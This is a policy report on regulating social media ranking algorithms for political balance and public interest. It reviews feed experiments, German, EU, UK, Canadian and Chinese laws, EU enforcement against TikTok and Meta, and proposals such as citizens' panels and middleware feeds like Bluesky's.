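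The engagement results indicate how much activity a platform might lose by adopting such a ranking. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. A platform could therefore probably adopt a calmer ranking with little loss of engagement. However, these figures don't measure whether users saw a fair range of views, and a polite feed could still show only one party's opinions.

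### The effects side by side

The table gives the main result of each study. "None detected" means that any effect was too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

| Study | What changed | People and duration | Main effect | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewit and colleagues | Anti-smoking messages on the air | 5,308 teenagers, 1966 to 1970 | Smoking rate 3.0 points lower | Replies to advertising |
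| Broockman and Kalla | Paid Fox viewers to watch CNN | 763 viewers, 4 weeks | Up to 13 points on particular beliefs; none detected on votes | Balance, choice of subjects |
| Martin and Yurukoglu | Fox's channel position | Cable viewers, over several years | Republican vote up 0.3 points for 2.5 more minutes a week | Balance |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 23,377 users, 3 months | None detected | Balance |
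| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on or off | 4,965 users, 7 weeks | On: 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Off: none detected | Balance |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 1,256 users, 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder | Hostility |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 users, 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller; none detected on news knowledge | Hostility, engagement, knowledge |

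The effect sizes can't be compared directly, because points on a belief question, degrees of warmth and points of vote share measure different things. The largest change in what people watched produced large changes in specific beliefs. No study found that showing people a better-balanced feed made them know more. The best evidence that slant matters comes from outlets and rankings that favoured one side, and it doesn't show that giving each side an equal share would undo the effect.

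### From individual users to a rule for everyone

In most of these feed experiments, a few thousand people had their feeds changed while everyone else kept the ordinary ranking. A law would change the ranking for everyone, so its effects could be larger or smaller than the experiments suggest.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. People who become less hostile share fewer hostile posts, so their friends would also see fewer. Writers and politicians would notice which posts now reached an audience and adjust. That adjustment could also weaken the effects, because campaigners who learned that a rule rewarded posts with approval from both sides, or gave the smaller side more exposure, would write posts to suit the rule. Nobody has a reason to do this for a browser extension used by a few thousand volunteers.

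Experiments on individuals also leave competing services as they are. If a balance rule made one feed dull or irritating, some users would move to another, as the Fox viewers went back to Fox. Stray and colleagues found that two of their five versions, including the one with added news, gave people clearly worse experiences. A small daily annoyance may not drive volunteers away over six months, but over several years it could push some of the audience to a service the rule didn't cover.

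Short experiments can also miss effects that grow over time. Martin and Yurukoglu's estimates of Fox's effect grew roughly fourteenfold between 2000 and 2008, so a seven-week experiment in 2000 would have missed nearly all of that growth. Users' feeds also include accounts they followed years ago because older rankings suggested them. The samples are narrow too, consisting of Americans in or near an election season who agreed to take part and mostly used desktop computers.

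The evidence from the anti-smoking messages has the opposite weakness. The rule and the tobacco companies' response to it affected every viewer in the country, so there was no comparison group. A platform could avoid both problems by changing the ranking for whole cities and leaving similar cities alone, so that most of a user's friends and local news outlets fell under the same ranking. Nobody outside the company could run that test without its cooperation or a legal power to require it.

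## Laws that set public-interest standards for ranking

European Union law now gives researchers a limited right to a platform's internal data, but not the right to order an experiment on a whole city. Several governments also regulate ranking directly. Depending on the law, companies must explain their ranking, assess the risks it creates, treat news publishers evenly or promote certain content. None of the main laws requires a social feed to give opposing political views equal exposure.

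### Germany's rule against discrimination

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the sixteen states, took effect in November 2020. It extends broadcasting law's aim of protecting a range of opinion to "media intermediaries", such as search engines, social networks and video sites that select and present other people's journalism. Services with fewer than a million monthly users in Germany are exempt.

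Section 93 requires an intermediary to publish, in understandable language, its main criteria for selecting, ordering and weighting content. Section 94 bars discrimination against journalistic services whose visibility the intermediary strongly influences (Gesetze Bayern, *MStV*). An intermediary breaks this rule if it systematically departs from its published criteria for or against a particular outlet without an objective reason, or if the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically hold outlets back.

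Suppose a search engine announces that it ranks news by relevance and freshness. If it quietly halves one newspaper's score, it is departing from its stated criteria. If it instead announces that it favours outlets that buy its advertising, it is following its criteria, but they are probably unfair. If it sends most readers to papers of one political leaning because more people click on them, section 94 probably offers no remedy, because the rule protects publishers from unequal treatment but doesn't guarantee readers any particular mix of views.

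Only the affected publisher can bring a complaint to a state media authority, although the authority can act on its own initiative when a breach is obvious. Readers have no right to complain, unlike American television viewers after the WLBT ruling of 1966.

In the first case, Google had agreed with the federal health ministry to display material from the ministry's health portal prominently when people searched for illnesses. The regulator for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein opened proceedings on 17 December 2020 (Etteldorf, *State media authority initiates proceedings against Google*, 2021). A Munich court stopped the arrangement under competition law in February 2021. In June, the state regulators' joint commission, ZAK, formally objected to it as discrimination (ZAK, *Neue Vorschriften zur Diskriminierungsfreiheit*, 2021).

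Google and the ministry had a reasonable public health argument, since official advice may well be better than advice from a portal funded by advertising. But German law keeps the state at a distance from broadcasting, and the ministry had obtained the best position on the page through an agreement with a private company.

ZAK rejected complaints from four regional publishers about Google News Showcase, a product that displays articles from publishers who have signed contracts with Google. It told them they didn't have to wait for an invitation from Google, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. ZAK also thought Showcase was probably a "media platform", which falls under different rules, so it never decided whether Google had discriminated. Similarly, Ofcom's rule did not apply to Jacob Rees-Mogg's newsreading on GB News because his programme belonged to another legal category.

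Outsiders can rarely show that a company has departed from its criteria without seeing its internal data. In February 2024 the regulator for North Rhine-Westphalia, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, asked for the power to investigate on its own initiative and for a duty on companies to help establish the facts. Its *Forderungskatalog Medienintermediäre* (2024) describes both as necessary for lasting enforcement of section 94.

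### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation that has applied in full since February 2024, covers online platforms generally and adds duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these largest services itself. According to the Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (2026), it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group on 31 August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine with 159.1 million monthly users.

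Under Article 27, a platform's terms must set out the main parameters of its ranking, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch easily from the part of the interface where the ranking appears. Numerical weights don't appear in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), and the law firm Freshfields advises that platforms need not disclose them or list every parameter.

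An explanation without numbers leaves out a lot. X could truthfully say that replies count more than likes without revealing that they count ten times as much. The statement would still be true if X cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, a change that reordered the feed in the earlier three-post example.

Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each ranking that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission*, Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform, or at least to release it from this duty. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

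A month earlier, an Amsterdam court had ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep their choice of a feed without profiling, because the apps kept switching them back to the personalised one. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought the case, and Meta appealed. Private groups can therefore enforce part of the DSA in national courts. A lasting choice is useful to people who want a feed without profiling, but the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that it may not undo the effect of earlier ranking.

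Article 40 gives researchers who study systemic risks access to data. Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok* reports that detailed rules on access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. Platforms have resisted even easier requests. By October 2025 the Commission had issued preliminary findings against four platforms over researchers' access to data.

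The broadest duty is to assess and reduce risk. Article 34 requires each of the largest services to analyse every year the risks that its design and use create, including harm to media freedom and pluralism, civic discourse, elections and mental health. The company must consider how its ranking contributes to those risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, and an independent auditor checks compliance each year.

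Broadcast regulators wrote the standard and judged whether stations had met it. Under the DSA, a company first describes the risks of its own service, and the Commission judges whether the description and the remedy are good enough. This suits a system that only the company fully understands, but it also lets the company define a risk so that its existing safeguards look sufficient.

### Proceedings on recommender systems

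By December 2026, the Commission had opened several cases about ranking but had not reached a final decision against an engagement-based feed. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

| Service | Subject | Opened | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Managing the risks of its recommender system | December 2023 | Commission widened the investigation in January 2026 |
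| TikTok | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations | February 2024 | Preliminary finding, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Repeated recommendation of harmful themes | February 2024 | Preliminary finding, November 2026 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design, including personalised recommendations | May 2024 | Preliminary finding, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Manipulation of recommendations around elections | December 2024 | No published finding by early November 2026 |

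The November case against TikTok is the most direct challenge to a ranking method. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that Commission officials called it their first case against a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as diet diaries. One such video may be harmless, but they argue that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable viewer.

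The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They also obtained internal documents and data, but an official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Officials keep the test methods secret so that platforms can't recognise and game the tests. Outsiders therefore can't check them either, so the main safeguard is TikTok's right to examine the evidence.

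The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal. In a feed that ranks videos by a weighted sum of predictions, this would mean setting the weight on expected viewing seconds to zero and raising the weight on stated preferences. The Commission would then influence the formula without choosing which subjects or opinions should rank higher. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

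Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows how a platform can acknowledge a risk without properly assessing it. In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to similar videos may harm users even if each video is permitted. But it gives a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and social comparison. TikTok lowers the category's risk from "Medium-High" to "Medium" after safeguards, partly because of figures for videos it removed. The main safeguard against repetition spaces out videos that TikTok allows, so removal figures can't show whether it works.

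This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok. The German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie complains in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the company has so far escaped far-reaching consequences, and thinks the Commission could already intervene. In April 2024 the Commission did threaten interim measures over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days and made binding commitments by August. But the rewards were a separate feature, and suspending them cost TikTok far less than redesigning its main feed would.

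Cases about political content have moved more slowly. The European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok in December 2024, after signs of foreign interference on the platform in Romania's presidential election. Its *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2025) says the investigation focuses on coordinated fake activity, automated exploitation of the recommender system, and policies on political advertising. On this theory, a campaign that manipulates the ranking could lead to a breach of the DSA. A breach would be much harder to establish if a feed favoured one party because its users engaged more with that party's posts.

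A case against Meta comes closer to the Fairness Doctrine's duty to cover public issues. In April 2024 the Commission began investigating Meta's policy of recommending fewer political posts on Facebook and Instagram. It is examining whether the policy was transparent enough and whether Meta had weighed its effect on civic discourse. The case became much less urgent in January 2025, when Meta announced that it would phase political content back in.

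By early November 2026, the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA, none of them for slanted ranking. It fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, and it fined two shopping sites, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). The DSA's protection of media pluralism therefore remains almost untested.

### Notice before a platform restricts journalism

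Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, gives news outlets a procedural protection on the largest platforms. An outlet declares that it is editorially independent of governments and political parties, answers to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body, and subjects AI-generated material to human review. A platform that accepts the declaration must normally give the outlet reasons and 24 hours to reply before removing its content or reducing its visibility for breaking the platform's terms.

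The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) tell platforms to judge a declaration only on these criteria. A platform may not reject an outlet because its articles break the platform's terms. It must also publish the declarations it receives. Fact-checkers and other civil society groups can report doubts about an outlet, and the platform should then seek confirmation from the regulator or self-regulatory body.

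This last step creates a risk familiar from broadcasting. A media regulator controlled by the government could confirm pro-government outlets as independent. Leaving the decision to the platform would avoid that problem but give the platform more power over who counts as a journalist.

Article 18 also does little about ordinary ranking. A platform must notify an outlet before demoting an article for breaking a rule, but not before ranking the same article low because its software predicts few clicks. The outlet may lose just as many readers either way.

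### Prominence in Britain and Canada

Britain's Media Act 2024 requires connected television platforms designated by the government to give appropriate prominence to public service players, such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX, and the content in them. According to SCL's *Ofcom updates about its progress implementing the Media Act*, Ofcom recommended platforms for designation in December 2025 and began consulting on a code of practice in January 2026. In a 2026 statement published by the UK Parliament, the government said it would make the designations "when parliamentary time allows".

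The law covers television menus but not the feed inside YouTube. In July 2025 Ofcom said it was critical for public service programmes to be prominent on YouTube, on fair commercial terms, and urged the government to consider legislation, especially for news and children's programmes. According to the BBC's *UK broadcasters 'need urgent boost from YouTube'*, children spend much more time on YouTube than with all public service broadcasters combined, and only about 20% of YouTube viewing in Britain is British-made content.

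Broadcast's *Google platform quiet on potential legislation* reports that YouTube didn't take a clear position on legislation and that the BBC avoided the question of prominence rules in its response. The government has promised to consider further reform of media law in general.

A prominence rule is much easier to apply to a feed than a balance rule, because the software needs to know only who published a video, not its political position. In the three-post example, the ballot explainer scored 0.400 and the angry attack 0.465. If the explainer came from a protected broadcaster and the law required a 20% bonus, its score would rise to 0.48 and it would rank first. British public service broadcasters must already be duly impartial on television, so promoting them would bring some of that impartiality into the feed without anyone judging individual posts.

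The rule would also favour established companies over small publishers and independent creators, as American broadcast regulation once protected the networks. It is also unclear whether viewers would learn more, since adding reputable news to feeds had no significant effect on knowledge in the experiment by Stray and colleagues.

Canada's Online Streaming Act, passed in April 2023, brought streaming services under the country's broadcasting law. The regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), can impose conditions on the "discoverability" of Canadian programmes, meaning how easily people come across them. The Act forbids the CRTC to require a specific algorithm or source code. A government direction of November 2023 also told the CRTC to prefer outcome-based rules that minimise changes to algorithms.

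Under this approach, a streaming service could add a row of Canadian films, recommend them by email or change its ranking, and the regulator would look at the result. If the CRTC measured the result by counting the Canadian titles on display, a service could comply with a row at the bottom of the page that hardly anyone reaches. Measuring exposure would prevent this but would make it harder to comply without changing the ranking.

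YouTube raised another objection while Parliament was debating the bill. If a service shows Canadian videos to people who don't want them, many will skip them, and software that learns from skips may then rank those videos lower abroad, where Canadian creators have most of their audience. YouTube had an interest in the outcome, but its objection follows from how engagement ranking works. A service could avoid the problem by ignoring reactions to promoted videos. The Act excludes most material that ordinary users upload. The CRTC turned to funding first, ordering larger streaming services in June 2024 to contribute 5% of their Canadian revenue to domestic programming.

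### China's mainstream values and an American purchasing rule

In China, the state itself sets the values that ranking must promote. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. The rules require companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content that supports the political order. Under Article 11, companies must display such material prominently, including on home pages, in lists of trending searches and in pop-up windows.

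Some other provisions resemble European law. Companies must explain the basic principles of their recommendations, let users switch personalisation off and provide a way to complain. They must also register with the authorities any algorithms that can influence public opinion. The off switch gives Chinese users some control over personalisation, but not over the trending lists and home pages where officials want approved content to appear.

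The provisions set small fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the authorities can suspend a service from posting new information. The threat of closure has proved more powerful than the fines. In April 2018, before these rules existed, regulators ordered ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to close its popular joke app Neihan Duanzi. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised for content that conflicted with "socialist core values" and promised to increase the company's moderation staff from 6,000 to 10,000.

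Chinese companies can in principle sue government agencies, but courts operate under the Communist Party's leadership, and a company that won a case would still need the same agencies' permission to operate. The American broadcasters who gave in to informal threats at least had courts that could rule against the FCC, as ABC's injunction shows.

The US executive order of July 2025 on ideological neutrality in language models sets its terms through government contracts rather than licenses, and it doesn't cover public feeds. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke those terms, it can charge the vendor for removing the model.

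### The laws compared

| Law | What it requires | Legal lever | Who may challenge | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Interstate Media Treaty | Process and equal treatment: publish criteria, do not discriminate against journalism | Media law that protects diversity of opinion | Affected publishers; regulators in obvious cases | Formal objections and orders; fines of up to €500,000 |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Process: explain ranking, offer a version without profiling, assess and reduce risks | Rules for all platforms, with extra duties above 45 million users | Users through national regulators and courts; companies in the EU courts | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
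| EU, Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Process: reasons and usually 24 hours' notice | Size of the platform and the outlet's declaration | Outlets with an accepted declaration | No fine in the Act itself |
| UK, Media Act 2024 | Prominence for public service broadcasters | Government designation of television platforms | Broadcasters, through Ofcom | Enforcement by Ofcom after designation |
| Canada, Online Streaming Act | Prominence for Canadian programmes | Broadcasting law extended to streaming | Participants in CRTC proceedings; companies in the Federal Court of Appeal | Penalties of up to C$10 million, or C$15 million for repeat breaches |
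| China, 2022 provisions | Prominence for "mainstream" values, with some process duties | Registration and state control of online services | Users can complain, but companies have little independent recourse | Warnings, suspension of updates, fines of up to 100,000 yuan |
| US, July 2025 order | Neutrality in purchased language models | Government contracts | Vendors, in contract disputes | Loss of the contract and removal costs |

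Maximum fines are a poor guide to how a law works in practice. For a company with €100 billion in annual turnover, the DSA's limit is €6 billion, or 12,000 times the German limit. But ZAK ruled on Google's health panels within six months, while the Commission needed 32 months to reach a preliminary finding on TikTok's repetitive feed. The German case was simpler because it concerned one visible arrangement with one publisher.

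The power to impose such large fines also makes political independence important, but politicians lead the Commission, which investigates, decides and sets the penalty. Companies can appeal to the EU's courts, but a platform facing several open investigations might change its ranking to please the Commission before any judge hears the case. Secret testing and a broad term such as "civic discourse" would make this pressure harder to detect. The German treaty gives officials less discretion because they must compare a company's treatment of one outlet with its published criteria, but it doesn't help readers when criteria that treat every outlet alike still produce one-sided feeds.

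## Proposals for who should set and supervise ranking standards

The Digital Services Act relies heavily on one political body, the European Commission, to act fairly. American scholars disagree about whether any public body should supervise ranking. Philip Napoli, a professor of public policy at Duke University, wants to revive much public interest regulation but not the Fairness Doctrine. Samples and Matzko want to keep government out and leave standards to private institutions.

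### What Napoli would revive

Napoli's 2019 book, *Social Media and the Public Interest*, is mainly about disinformation. American courts have long assumed that the best answer to false speech is more speech. As Perlman (2021) explains in a review, Napoli thinks this assumption fails when software decides who sees what, because a correction may never reach the people who saw the falsehood.

Napoli proposes that platforms rank for diversity, so that users see varied and credible sources. He would give professional journalists back some of their influence over what people see, and create a social media council to set industry standards. Policymakers, companies, civil society groups and users would share the work. He also wants courts to accept that the First Amendment allows government to promote the conditions for self-government, a view close to *Red Lion*'s emphasis on listeners' rights.

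Perlman praises Napoli's book but doubts that disinformation explains as much as he suggests. She cites another scholar's argument that racial anxiety, not fake news, drew voters to Donald Trump in 2016.

A regulator would need a legal basis, and Napoli proposes one in *User Data as Public Resource*. Broadcasters have public-interest duties because they use the public's spectrum. He argues that the combined data of all a platform's users is also a public resource, so a company that makes money from it should accept similar duties.

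This argument doesn't depend on scarcity, since two companies can use the same data without interfering with each other. It extends the idea of the licensee as a trustee to companies that hold no licence. But Congress would first have to treat the data as public property, and no court has tested the theory. If it succeeded, companies would depend on officials for access to data they can't operate without, and a similar dependence made broadcasters easy to threaten.

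### What Napoli rejects

Napoli argues against the Fairness Doctrine in *Lessons for social media from the Fairness Doctrine* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2020). He points out that every user's feed is in effect a separate newscast, which makes the doctrine far harder to apply. He also mentions the chilling effect broadcasters described and the Johnson and Nixon administrations' attempts to use the doctrine against bad press.

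Napoli's main objection to a duty to present both sides is that it treats false claims as if they were as credible as true ones. He says the fairness doctrine let tobacco companies answer reports that cigarettes cause cancer. But the doctrine also put anti-smoking messages on every network, and the FCC eventually stopped treating the health effects of smoking as controversial. Officials had to decide when that question was settled, and Napoli's proposal involves a similar decision, because if platforms must favour credible sources, someone has to decide which sources are credible.

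He expects conditions on Section 230 protection to backfire too. Platforms that feared liability for moderating might stop moderating, much as broadcasters said they had avoided controversial topics. He conceded in 2020 that the American debate about ownership of user data seemed to be making no progress.

### Why Samples and Matzko expect abuse

Samples and Matzko argue that there is no single public interest for a regulator to find. In the 1941 fight over newspapers that owned radio stations, Roosevelt, the newspaper owners and the FCC's chairman all claimed to be defending the public interest. Samples and Matzko add that sincere reformers create powers that partisan officials then use.

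Their most original argument is that a rule requiring votes from both parties would protect Democrats and Republicans from each other but do little for speakers whom both parties dislike. The Federal Radio Commission labelled stations owned by the Socialist Party and the Chicago Federation of Labor "propaganda" stations. Both partly resisted its pressure by organising national campaigns, and the philosopher John Dewey spoke up for the Socialist station. Bob Shuler, the Los Angeles preacher who lost his station, had few political allies.

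All four episodes the essay examines are abuses, so it can't show how often public interest regulation went wrong. It leaves out WLBT, the segregationist television station, and the campaigners who won free airtime to reply to paid advertising. Still, the worst cases are the right ones for studying what a hostile administration could do with a new power.

Samples and Matzko would challenge any such regulation of platforms in court and put the burden of proof on its supporters. Matzko gives a fuller alternative in an article for the Cato Institute, proposing that platforms create independent, industry-wide bodies to recommend good practice and regularly audit policies, algorithms and moderation decisions. He calls Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over moderation, a promising first step. Samples became one of the board's first members in May 2020, the month his essay with Matzko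 appeared.

Matzko cites the film industry's rating board as a precedent. The studios created it in the 1960s to head off government censorship. That history weakens his case, because he and Samples warn that platforms trying to avoid regulation might adopt shared standards that suppress radical speech. Private governance can therefore pass on political pressure while hiding its source. It also leaves the industry in charge. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute concludes from the broadcasting reforms of the 1940s that self-regulation has limits.

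### Four designs

The proposals come down to four ways of setting a standard.

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who can contest it | What limits bending | Cost to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rule | Legislature or regulator | Platforms in court; users and publishers by complaint, if the law allows | A published measure that outsiders can recalculate | A post's reach depends on which side the software assigns it to |
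| Process regulation | Legislature names the risks; the company chooses its measures | Platforms in court; users and publishers mostly by complaint | Published assessments, outside auditors and court review | Companies may demote lawful posts that look risky |
| Citizens' panel | Randomly selected people, though someone else turns their answer into weights | Interested parties can give evidence, usually with no right of appeal | Selection by lottery and short terms | Unpopular views may rank lower |
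| Competing ranking services | Whoever runs each service | Users switch service; publishers try another one; platforms can refuse access unless a law prevents it | Competition, if the platform shares its data | A service can exclude a speaker, but only from its own feed |

### A regulator that sets the outcome

An outcome rule takes four steps:

1. The law names a result, such as a minimum share of exposure for each side of a ballot measure.
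2. The regulator decides what to measure: one person's feed or the whole platform, over a day or a month, and by which labels.
3. The platform reports its figures, and the regulator checks them against logs or test accounts.
4. If the platform misses the target, the regulator orders a change or imposes a fine.

Senator Hawley's 2019 bill would have asked commissioners to certify platforms as politically neutral without giving them a numerical standard. Websites that felt mistreated could have submitted complaints and testified at the hearings. Samples and Matzko explain how a president could have exploited this. In May 2019 the White House invited conservatives who felt censored to submit complaints, and three months later it used the complaints to justify drafting an order against biased platforms. It never issued the order. Under Hawley's bill, the same complaints could have gone straight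 into certification hearings.

Defenders of outcome rules can reply that a number is harder to manipulate than a phrase like "political neutrality". French airtime figures showed that a conservative channel had shifted some parties to nighttime slots, and that the state's own radio stations had done the same to parties on the other side. But a French minister's party is publicly known, whereas software has to infer which side most posts are on and often gets it wrong.

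Outcome rules work best where the labels aren't in dispute, such as for the official accounts of parties during an election campaign. Even then, a platform could comply by showing no campaign posts at all, so the rule would also have to require a minimum amount of coverage, a duty the FCC hardly ever enforced on broadcasters.

### A regulator that checks the process

Under process regulation, the company lists the risks its ranking creates and chooses how to reduce them. An outside auditor checks the work, and the regulator then accepts it or demands more. The Digital Services Act follows this pattern.

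A Canadian citizens' assembly recommended that platforms owe their users a duty of care, supervised by a Digital Safety Commission that would demand far more transparency (Johnson and MacLeod, 2026, *That Time When 42 Random Canadians Tried to Fix the Internet*). The government's proposed Online Harms Act of 2024 drew on the assembly's report. Critics, including the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, thought the bill threatened free expression. It died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau resigned and Parliament was suspended.

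Process rules may lead companies to produce documents without changing their feeds. There is limited evidence of this from American broadcasting, where the FCC's 1981 decision to stop requiring stations to survey community leaders had little measurable effect on station formats. TikTok's reliance on removal figures in its risk assessment is a more recent example.

Supporters of process rules can answer that officials don't choose which views to promote under these rules, so a change of government matters less. The required documents also give researchers and courts something to examine, but whether that is enough depends on who is allowed to act on them. The FCC renewed WLBT's licence until viewers gathered their own evidence and won the right to contest it. Letting user groups and publishers challenge a risk assessment would therefore probably do more than raising the maximum fine.

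The harm to speakers is less visible. A company under investigation over diet videos might demote everything on the subject, including a clinic's advice on recovering from an eating disorder. The clinic might never learn why its audience shrank, and it would have no decision to appeal.

### Citizens' panels

A panel starts with invitations to a random sample of the population. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper about using panels to govern data, explains that those who accept enter a lottery, which organisers typically adjust so that the members resemble the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the question in groups and agree on recommendations.

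The exercise closest to a ranking decision took place in 2022, when Meta and BIT, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, ran three online assemblies with more than 250 people from five countries. Participants considered what Facebook should do about climate posts that are misleading, low in quality or incomplete, but not necessarily false. They favoured the same leading options across countries and agreed that Meta should curb the spread of such posts. BIT treated the result as a shortlist that Meta could refine and test, so the assemblies did not set any ranking weights.

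Meta also kept the final decision in its later forums. In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), it announced a larger forum on behaviour in virtual reality and described the recommendations as "non-binding". Meta says this forum played a direct role in its decision to offer automatic speech detection in its public virtual worlds.

Germany held a more ambitious exercise in 2024. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Forum against Fakes* (2024) reports that more than 120 randomly selected people met for nine days to discuss disinformation. Only three of their 15 recommendations were about social networks. Participants wanted algorithms to stop the spread of posts flagged as disinformation and platforms to spend 1% of worldwide turnover on countermeasures. Mehr Demokratie, a group that campaigns for direct democracy, counts 15 of the assembly's proposals as implemented by February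 2026. Many of the proposals were for school lessons and public campaigns, so the count is a poor guide to whether feeds changed.

A panel can agree on a value without deciding how much weight it should have in the ranking, which leaves a lot of power with whoever sets that weight. Meese and Herbertson (2025) report in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* that NPO, the Dutch public broadcaster, polls thousands of people a day through a mobile app about the public value of what they have watched. NPO then uses the results as a weight in its recommender.

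The table applies this idea to the earlier example of three posts, using invented public-value ratings. The software multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the result to the engagement score.

| Post | Engagement score | Public value rating | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.270 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.330 |
| Angry attack | 0.465 | 0.2 | **0.485** | 0.505 |
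| Ballot explainer | 0.400 | 0.8 | 0.480 | **0.560** |

The explainer ranks above the attack only when the weight on public value exceeds about 0.108. A company could set the weight at 0.1 and truthfully say that it had added public value to its ranking at a panel's request, even though the order had not changed. To have real influence, a panel would have to choose between sample feeds, or at least approve the resulting order.

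NPO's ratings come only from people who watched the programmes. Meese and Herbertson instead plan to ask a nationally representative sample of Australians to rate news articles, and to use the answers to estimate scores for other articles. They would also keep separate scores for groups with different civic priorities, so that the majority's taste doesn't decide what everyone sees. They had not run the survey when they published the method.

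Sceptics of panels say that the organisers choose the question and the experts, and can steer the answer. *From Clicks to Consensus* responds that research has found high-quality discussion in panels, and that panels can overcome polarisation and are not easily manipulated by elites. One Canadian member, the software developer Fauzia Bajwa, dropped her opposition to online anonymity after others explained why their safety depended on it. Her account comes from the assembly's organisers, who run such exercises professionally.

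Members chosen by lottery serve for only a few days, which also gives parties less time to form blocs than they had on German broadcasting councils. But a panel that disbands can't supervise software that changes as often as X's does. It also can't make anyone follow its advice. "I don't see how you can force the government to listen to you," Bajwa said of the Canadian assembly.

### Choosing among ranking services

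Middleware is third-party software that selects or filters a platform's posts for users who choose it. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) credits the idea to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues. A civil rights group, a newspaper and a church could each offer its own ranking of the same posts. No public body would have to define balance, and a user who disliked one standard could switch to another.

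Since 2023, Bluesky, a social network with more than 45 million users, has let users choose feeds ranked on outside servers. *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains how this works through the example of a feed that collects posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows. The user pins the feed to a menu in the app. When she opens it, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's server, which returns an ordered list of posts for the app to display.

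Uptake of custom feeds is very uneven. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. More than 39,000 of the feeds had no likes. Among the others, the median had three likes and the most popular had 50,757. Only 121 feeds had more than 1,000 likes. In 78.8% of all feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked any of its latest 500 posts.

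Those figures understate use, because Bluesky's public data doesn't show who pins or reads a feed. Still, most custom feeds appear to be hobbies with almost no audience. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* reports simulations in which choice benefits both users and niche creators, but the simulations assume that users pick the algorithm that serves them best. Several Bluesky creators told Zhou and colleagues that new users don't know custom feeds exist. One complained that the search page still promotes the same feeds as two years ago, all in English and often about the United States.

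Running costs also limit competition. The developer of one popular feed-building tool said about 150 sponsors used to cover most of the tool's server bills but no longer do. The maker of one of the largest news feeds, which shows posts only from vetted organisations, estimated its advertising income at $2,000 to $3,000 over a year. Bluesky's own feed can learn from clicks and views that outsiders mostly have not been able to see, although one creator said the company had recently begun to share such data.

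Users can also set their own ranking instead of picking a ready-made service. *Alexandria* (2025) offers a library of 78 values, from which people choose the ones they want to see more of, and software reorders their feed to match. People who tried it found it easier to identify values that matched their needs in the full library than in a set taken from a single theory of values. A controlled experiment with 257 people then compared how they used the two. But Zhou and colleagues note that tools that rearrange a feed after delivery can use only the posts the platform has already selected.

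Broadcast evidence gives reason to doubt that choice will widen what people see. The Fox viewers who were paid to watch CNN mostly went back to their old habits when the payments stopped. On Bluesky, a personalised "For You" feed recently became the most liked custom feed. Supporters of middleware can reply that users made this choice and can reverse it, whereas listeners could not change a broadcast schedule.

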